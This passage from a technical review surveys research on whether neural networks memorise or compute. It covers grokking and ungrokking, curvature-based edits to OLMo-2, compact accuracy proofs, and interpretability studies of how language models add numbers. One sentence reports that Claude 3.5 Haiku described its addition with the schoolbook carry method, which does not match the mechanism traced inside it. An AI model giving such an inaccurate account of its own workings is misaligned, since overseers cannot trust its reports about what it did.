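Varma and colleagues tested these ideas on one-layer transformers, mainly with addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers to measure the weight norm that memorising alone requires. To measure the norm that the general circuit requires, they trained others on large sets of correct sums and checked that over 95% of the size of their logits came from the wave pattern that the Clock produces. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce logits of the same size, while the general ones did not.

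The norms varied widely between runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones. Using random answers may also overstate the norm needed to store correct sums, since a table of correct sums can use one entry for both 40 + 30 and 30 + 40.

A more surprising prediction was that a network could lose an algorithm it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks to 100% accuracy on all the pairs, then continued training them on only some. If the remaining set was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The networks had seen no new or conflicting data, so the smaller training set alone caused the loss. The drop in accuracy was sharp and happened at nearly the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts.

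Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues ran 200 training runs with 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each, and at least six finished with middling accuracy on new pairs. Many others stayed at that level for millions of passes before generalising fully. The theory allows a mixture but doesn't require it, since training could also have settled on one circuit.

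The critical size depends on the network's starting point as well as the task. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy on new pairs with roughly 2,000 training pairs, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept of a critical size oversimplified. Grokking can also happen without weight decay, so something else must favour general circuits too, and they suspect it is gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights.

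An experimenter can learn little from the weight norm of one trained network, and has to train the same design on datasets of several sizes to see how the norm grows with the amount of data. In a very small task, even the full set of inputs may be smaller than the critical size. Training would then favour a lookup table even though the network had seen every input.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

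Loss curvature may help identify which weights are used for memorisation. It measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. Earlier studies found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because small changes to the weights can break an exact match.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that averaging curvature over many examples reverses the pattern. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised examples has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and none along the others'. The average curvature along each of these directions is only 0.1, while a direction that every example uses with a curvature of 1 averages 1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore candidates for memorisation.

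To estimate the average curvature for a weight matrix W, Merullo and colleagues record the activations a that enter it and the gradients g of the error at its output. They then use the approximation

$$F_W\approx \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]\otimes\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}] .$$

𝔼 denotes an average over the data, and ⊗ combines the two matrices into one that covers every pair of input and output directions. The main axes of the two averages, v<sub>j</sub> for activations and u<sub>i</sub> for gradients, split W into components:

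$$W=\sum_{i,j}\left(u_i^{\top}Wv_j\right)u_iv_j^{\top} .$$

If the averages have strength μ<sub>j</sub> along v<sub>j</sub> and λ<sub>i</sub> along u<sub>i</sub>, the component's curvature is approximately λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>. Merullo and colleagues keep the components with the highest estimated curvature, enough to make up a chosen share of the total, such as 60%, and delete the rest. The calculation doesn't need examples labelled as memorised, although the researchers used such labels to choose which layers to edit.

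They first tried this edit on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images, so they knew which labels it had to memorise. After the edit, the network reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. In this case, the deleted components had clearly been overriding a working classifier.

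### What happened to arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues then edited three layers of OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion parameters and openly available training data. When given the openings of passages it had memorised, the model continued them word for word 99.9% of the time before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.0 to 22.8.

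| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed arithmetic more than the reasoning around it. In one word problem, the edited model produced the same steps as the original model and correctly calculated that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added these to 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, the edit lowered the mathematics score from 23.4% to 15.8% but left the computer science score at about 26%.

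Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that use a few specialised directions. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because low average curvature indicates only that a component matters to few of the sampled inputs. A general procedure for addition will also have low average curvature if little of the sampled text involves addition.

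The results for facts suggest that the edit's effect depends on how common a relation is. Accuracy changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on a rare one, a company's chief executive, even though both kinds of fact have to be stored. Measuring curvature on a sample of only sums would be more informative about arithmetic, because it would be easier to distinguish directions that all sums share from those specific to individual sums.

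Curvature is also hard to compare between networks. Chatterjee and Mishchenko note that most measures of this kind depend on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the curvature but not the outputs. Merullo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by ranking components within a single matrix, since scaling the whole matrix doesn't change their order.

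*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds similar limits in image generators, using curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. During training, the curvature on training images and on new ones begins to diverge when the model starts to memorise. But the curvature for an individual image does not reflect how many copies of it the model produces. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) studies memorised label noise with a model that includes a "barcode", a block that carries no information about the population but correlates with possible label errors. This is close to the idea behind counterfactual simulation, in which a signal matters because it identifies an example, not because it carries general information about the answer.

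### Proving accuracy without running every input

If we can prove a network's accuracy with a short argument about its weights, the network must have some structure that makes the short proof possible. In a lookup table of whole inputs, one correct entry implies nothing about the others, so we would have to check every entry to prove the table's accuracy.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and prove that the bound holds. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. At one extreme, the program runs the network on every input and finds the exact accuracy, and at the other, it returns zero without computing anything.

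The networks were small transformers with a single attention layer, trained to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which allows 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible inputs. They learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so that the largest dominated, and then to copy the number that received the most attention.

This allows a much shorter proof. Attention produces a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers, so Gross and colleagues could show that a network is right on a mixed input if it is right on certain simpler ones. For the input (12, 50, 7, 31), the simpler inputs keep 50 as the largest number and 31 as the last, and include at most one other number, as in (12, 50, 12, 31) and (7, 50, 7, 31). The program therefore only has to check inputs with up to three different numbers. Grouping many small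 numbers together and assuming the worst case for each group makes the proof shorter still.

| Method | Operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers, with a refined bound | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| Group small numbers, with a simple bound | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |

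The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and still establishes 95% accuracy, which would not be possible for a table with unrelated entries.

However, a weak bound does not imply that a network has learned a lookup table. The last two proofs concern the same networks and are of similar length, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. The weaker proof adds the worst cases of two parts of the network, even when these can't occur together because they require different values of a number that both parts share. The stronger proof first separates out the effect of that number. Another proof of similar length could guarantee an accuracy of only 0.0003%, although the networks were almost always right.

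Small errors cause much of this difficulty. Causal scrubbing fills the unexplained parts of a network with activations from random inputs, but a proof has to assume the worst possible values. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each approximation was close, but the worst possible combination of the errors made the bound useless. They had no short argument for why the errors don't combine this way, and they expect the same problem in larger networks.

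*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations found by other methods, since a good explanation should make the proof both shorter and tighter. But a short proof doesn't show that every step is a calculation. For example, if a network adds three digits using two chained lookup tables, checking the tables' 290 rows would prove that the network is right on all 1,000 inputs, even though it looks up every sum.

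### Rectangles under a curve

Modular addition is a harder case, because its networks have a layer of neurons between the embeddings and the logits. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this layer in networks that use the Pizza algorithm. Earlier work had confirmed what the layer does by running it on every pair of numbers, which gives a description no shorter than a table of its outputs.

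They found that the layer approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c)) .$$

The right-hand side is proportional to the Clock's score for the answer c. Each neuron has its own phase φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. Its weights set the rectangle's width, and its activation and phase set the height. With enough neurons at evenly spaced phases, the rectangles' total area is close to the integral.

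The slope of the curve for the non-linear part of the layer never exceeds 2, so the error of each rectangle has a limit that depends only on its width and position, both of which come from the weights. The sum of these limits, plus a small allowance for imperfect phases, bounds the error for every a, b and c without running the model on any input pair.

For the four circles in the main network, this gives upper bounds on the relative error of 48% to 70%, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose, but any bound below 100% is informative, and computing them takes time proportional to the number of parameters. They cover only how well the layer approximates the integral, so they don't prove that the network adds correctly.

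But the integral doesn't fully account for the network's logits. Overall, the Clock formula fits them better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This second wave works like the doubled-angle companion circles in Zhong and colleagues' network.

### Learning speed as evidence

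Besides the 100 networks that computed 2x + 2, Morrison and colleagues studied 60 that classified images partly by which of two groups a shape belonged to. They used relearning speed to infer each network's algorithm. A network could detect each group as a whole, or detect every shape separately and assign it a value. The second method resembles a small table with one row per shape, and it should adapt faster when the experimenter regroups the shapes. By this standard, 29 networks used group detectors and 24 used separate shape detectors.

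The result can depend on the training method, however. Morrison and colleagues built a tiny network by hand that doubles its input and then adds 2. Under ordinary training, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, as expected. When they started from the same network but also penalised differences between its weights, it learned 4x + 4 faster, which, under their test, would indicate that it adds 1 first and then doubles. Morrison and colleagues leave open whether the test was wrong in the second case or a network's algorithm depends partly on how it learns.

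## Do large language models add numbers by table or by algorithm?

Language models learn to add mostly from ordinary text, without being given a rule. A model with billions of parameters could easily store all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The weight edit by Merullo and colleagues harmed a model's arithmetic but did not show whether the model had stored its sums or calculated them. Other researchers have removed training examples, traced circuits, labelled neurons and fitted curves to hidden states.

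### Removing neighbouring sums

An early test measured only accuracy. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, to add two numbers from 0 to 99. When trained on a random 70% of the sums, the model got all the others right. When they instead held out a square block of 441 sums, in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and trained it on the rest, it did well near the edges of the block but failed in the middle. Larger models, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, showed a similar pattern.

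A plain table of whole sums would also have failed on the random split, so GPT-2 did not rely on one. But a general rule for addition should have worked in the middle of the block, where GPT-2 failed. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models relied on similar training examples, which they call case-based reasoning.

Another explanation is that removing the block took away examples needed to learn a rule. The block contains every sum of two numbers in the forties, so a procedure that looks up pairs of tens digits would have had no example of the pair 4 and 4. A block half as wide leaves some examples of every pair of tens digits, and GPT-2 got every sum in that block right. But missing digit pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the model succeeded near the edges of the larger block, where the same pairs were missing.

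Writing out the working changed which sums GPT-2 got right. When it learned to add digit by digit, it generally succeeded if it had seen every step in training. It failed on 47 + 48 because no training example had the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, but it got 42 + 43 right because it had seen 4 + 4 in other sums.

Hu and colleagues accept that following a rule also requires some memorised facts, such as 2 + 7 = 9. They count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of such facts and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. Written column addition of two numbers seems to meet this definition, since it involves only 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. They still classify it as case-based, because the model could not get from 4 + 4 to 4 + 4 + 1 by itself.

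They also held out examples in the modular addition task that Zhong and colleagues used. Accuracy on the held-out sums rose late in training, as in grokking, but stayed far below training accuracy. The choice of training examples, as well as their number, can therefore affect whether a network learns a general algorithm.

These models were fine-tuned on one narrow task. To repeat the test on what a language model learns from ordinary text, researchers would have to remove blocks of sums from an enormous training set and retrain the model. Most later work has instead examined the internals of models that were already trained.

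### A rough size and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute for its neurons from 30 million "features", each active on few inputs and often with a recognisable meaning. They then traced how the features influenced one another on a given input, and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

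Researchers found two parallel paths in a language model computing 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be off by any amount less than 5, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

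This method doesn't involve carrying a 1, but when the model was asked how it got 95, its explanation was the one taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature because the model has in effect memorised the last digits of single-digit sums. But this table has no entry for 36 + 59 as a whole. The same entry can be used for all 200 of the 10,000 pairs in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A table with 55 entries, one for each unordered pair of last digits, would cover all 10,000. By the definition used so far, a small table reused in this way is one step of an algorithm, like the ten-row table in the program that reduces x modulo 10 and then squares the remainder. People who add on paper also rely on memorised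 single-digit sums.

The same feature was active in texts with no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a column of costs that rose by a fixed amount. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36.

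When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. If the model had been reciting a memorised citation, the year would not have changed in this way, so the model was using the last-digit step.

This mechanism would complicate a same-answer comparison. The sums 36 + 59 and 47 + 48 both equal 95, but the first uses the last-digit entry for 6 and 9, while the second uses the entry for 7 and 8. The model's internal states for the two sums should differ at that step and begin to agree only once it has represented "ends in 5".

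The study does not report how many of the 10,000 sums follow these paths. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried across all topics, and that they chose successful cases to present. Their substitute model also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four open-weight models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used state swaps to find the parts that matter for arithmetic, then replaced the activations of all other parts with averages. In Llama3-8B, the remaining circuit kept 96% of the correct answer's score, measured relative to the highest logit. About 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer in the model's middle and later layers were enough to answer correctly.

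Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For 226 − 68 = 158, one relevant neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers, remainders or particular digits. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. A neuron matched a pattern if the inputs that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those the pattern predicted.

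Several neurons together determine the answer. Suppose one promotes results from 150 to 180 and another promotes results ending in 8. Together they leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third neuron with a different range could narrow these to 158. McCracken and colleagues similarly described small networks trained on modular addition as intersecting groups of candidate answers.

To check that the patterns mattered, Nikankin and colleagues took one label at a time and deleted all the neurons that had it. Accuracy on sums that fitted the label fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and other sums were less affected. Deleting neurons with several labels relevant to the same sum reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia, removing 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage examined, from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. The researchers found no sign that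 the heuristics had replaced an earlier table during that period.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a combination of many memorised rules, rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation. The paper uses "algorithm" more strictly than the opening definitions do. By those definitions, the mechanism is closer to an algorithm than to a table of whole sums, even though it sometimes fails, because a neuron for results between 150 and 180 is used for a great many inputs.

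The account only partly explains those failures. Sums that the model got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than sums it got right, though these neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must also already receive some information about the result, and the account doesn't explain how the model computes that information earlier on.

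### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for that information in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. On the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, these models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the hidden state for a number a by

$$h_a\approx C\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right)^{\!\top},$$

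with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fitted to the data, turns these nine values into a full hidden state. A number's position along a line and around a circle traces a helix, and here four circles share one line.

One proposal is that the models add by the Clock procedure, which places numbers on circles and adds their angles. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180, the position of all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95.

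To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the state for its first number with the fitted state for another number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real state. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, which is a useful control because a flexible enough map can fit almost any algorithm.

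In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted lines and waves to the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted values preserved about 75% of the performance.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" does not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices, the step that performs the addition. It suggests that they use trigonometric identities, as in the Clock algorithm, but allows that this could be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

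### Do the accounts conflict?

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't fully explain their disagreement. Both found that attention brings the numbers to the last position and that a small share of neurons in the middle and later layers produces the answer. They disagree about whether those neurons carry out one procedure or many separate rules.

Some of the rules may be periodic responses to a + b. A neuron whose input rises and falls with a + b over a period of 10 will look like a heuristic for the last digit, and one with a period of 2 will look like a heuristic for odd or even results. A single wave isn't enough to identify a range. With a period of 100, a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 would respond equally to results from 50 to 80, unless the linear part of the helix suppressed its response to the lower range.

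One experiment suggests that the heuristics depend on the helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark deleted only the helix directions from a number's hidden state in GPT-J, performance dropped about as much as when they deleted the whole state. Any heuristic neurons used in addition must therefore get most of the information they use from those directions. This doesn't show that the neurons' responses to the sum follow a single formula.

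The last-digit table in Claude 3.5 Haiku could fill the gap in the helix account. A rough sum is easy to get because the two numbers' values add when attention copies them onto the same line. The last digit is harder because it requires a non-linear step, such as the Clock's multiplication or a feature for each pair of last digits. Haiku appears to use pair features, but nobody in these studies tested whether GPT-J does the same, so the combined account remains a guess.

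The percentages can't show which account is better, because they measure different things. The 96% for Llama3-8B is the share of the correct answer's score that the chosen circuit preserves, and it would be just as high if the circuit contained a table. The 91% is the share of neurons that fit a label, some only loosely. The 75% for GPT-J comes closest to measuring how much of the behaviour an explanation reproduces, but the fitted curves describe only the neurons' inputs, and the network itself computes the rest. Still, none of the three accounts gives each sum its own table entry.

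### Longer sums and other formats

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, 10,000 problems that each required adding three ten-digit numbers. There are about 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> such problems, so no model could store them all. The model writes its answer one digit at a time, starting with the first, and knowing the last digit of the total would not help it find the first digits.

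In the last layer, the hidden states formed ten groups, one for each digit the model was about to write. Each group split further by the carry from the columns to the right, so a 3 that included no carry had a different state from a 3 that included a carry of 1. The plots of these groups come from a projection that can distort distances, but a linear probe also recovered the carry correctly 96.8% of the time. Later positions in a transformer cannot access the last layer's output, so the carry no longer serves any purpose there. States with the same next digit can therefore differ systematically even just before the output.

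Wen and colleagues think that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity,

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\cdots,$$

where r<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r<sub>2</sub> is the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 238 + 329, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 24, so Φ is 0.9 + 0.24 = 1.14 and the carry is 1.

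If the estimate is slightly noisy, errors should cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and they did. The best-fitting noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. With that much noise, the chance of a wrong carry is about 42% when Φ is 0.99, 2% when it is 0.9 and practically zero when it is 0.5. Gaps in a table would not be expected to fall on these sums in particular, and exact column addition would produce no errors. The errors therefore suggest a procedure with an imprecise step.

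A second experiment found that the carry was the weak step. Wen and colleagues used probes to read the column's own sum and the carry, then corrected the model's digit when it did not match them. After this correction, 86.7% of digits were right. Using the true carry instead of the probe's reading raised the figure to 96.0%, while using the true column sum instead raised it only to 90.5%.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models use the same neurons when a problem appears in symbols, in words or as computer code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared neurons for addition also received exactly the same kinds of label in every format. Nearly four in five of the labels for written sums concerned the result rather than the two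 numbers, which fits the idea that the later layers mostly turn a sum into an answer.

The model solved some problems in one format but failed them in another. Copying the activations of the shared neurons, about 50 per layer, from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

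Naganna and colleagues infer that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from its activations. But the donor and the failed problem contained the same numbers, so the copied neurons may just have carried the right answer. The swap started at layer 16, and a probe could read the answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards. A model that looked up whole sums could also pass this test. It would be more informative to use a donor with different numbers and check whether the model then gave the donor's answer.

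The studies cover the following models:

| Study | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-2, GPT-2-medium, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 | Outputs only |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Internal |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Internal |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Internal |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Internal |
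| Naganna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B | Internal |

None of these is a leading model of 2026, and the internal studies concern answers given without written working. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats how language models do arithmetic as an open problem, with no unified explanation. In its tests on addition, swapping in one of the numbers from another sum lowered the original answer's probability in the early to middle layers, which is consistent with later layers working on information they have already received.

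### What a same-answer comparison would need

The most useful place to compare a language model's hidden states for 36 + 59 and 47 + 48 is the last position before the answer, in the layers where the sum is forming (up to about layer 19 in Llama-3-8B). Agreement in much later layers is weak evidence because any model that answers correctly should show it. Agreement along the line of the helix is also weak evidence, since copying both numbers onto one line makes same-answer states match there without any step that finds the last digit.

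The additions being compared must have the same number of digits, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break in GPT-J's states at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. Comparing 36 + 59 with 47 + 48 avoids this break because all the addends and the answer, 95, have two digits. For a comparison with different answers, 36 + 59 and 25 + 48 are suitable because each addend again changes by 11 and the new answer, 73, also has two digits.

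Models also split numbers into tokens differently. GPT-J treats each number up to 361 as one token, Pythia-6.9B does so up to 557 and Llama3.1-8B up to 999, while Qwen3 uses one token per digit. The experimenter can compare whole answers when each number is one token, but has to compare digit by digit when each digit is a separate token. In that case, the inputs should be sorted by carry as well as by the next digit. Otherwise, if a model tracks carries, its states for the same answer would seem to vary for no reason. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not apply to models that read single digits.

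Frequency in the training text is harder to control. A model has probably seen 50 + 50 far more often than 47 + 53, and might store the answer to the first but compute the second. If the training text is public, the experimenter can count how often each sum occurs and compare only sums with similar counts, or check whether agreement between internal states changes as sums become rarer. If the text isn't public, the experimenter can place sums in invented tables of dates or costs. Sums presented this way are less likely to have appeared in the training text with their answers.

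The problems should also be written in the same format. On multiplication problems with answers below 1,000, Llama-3-8B got 97% right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words, so mixing formats would combine problems on which the model's accuracy differs.

The experimenter should also keep the sums that the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Naganna and colleagues all selected correctly answered problems to identify the circuit. That makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but it would also remove the gaps that might indicate a table. For Pythia-6.9B, it would discard more than a fifth of the sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.
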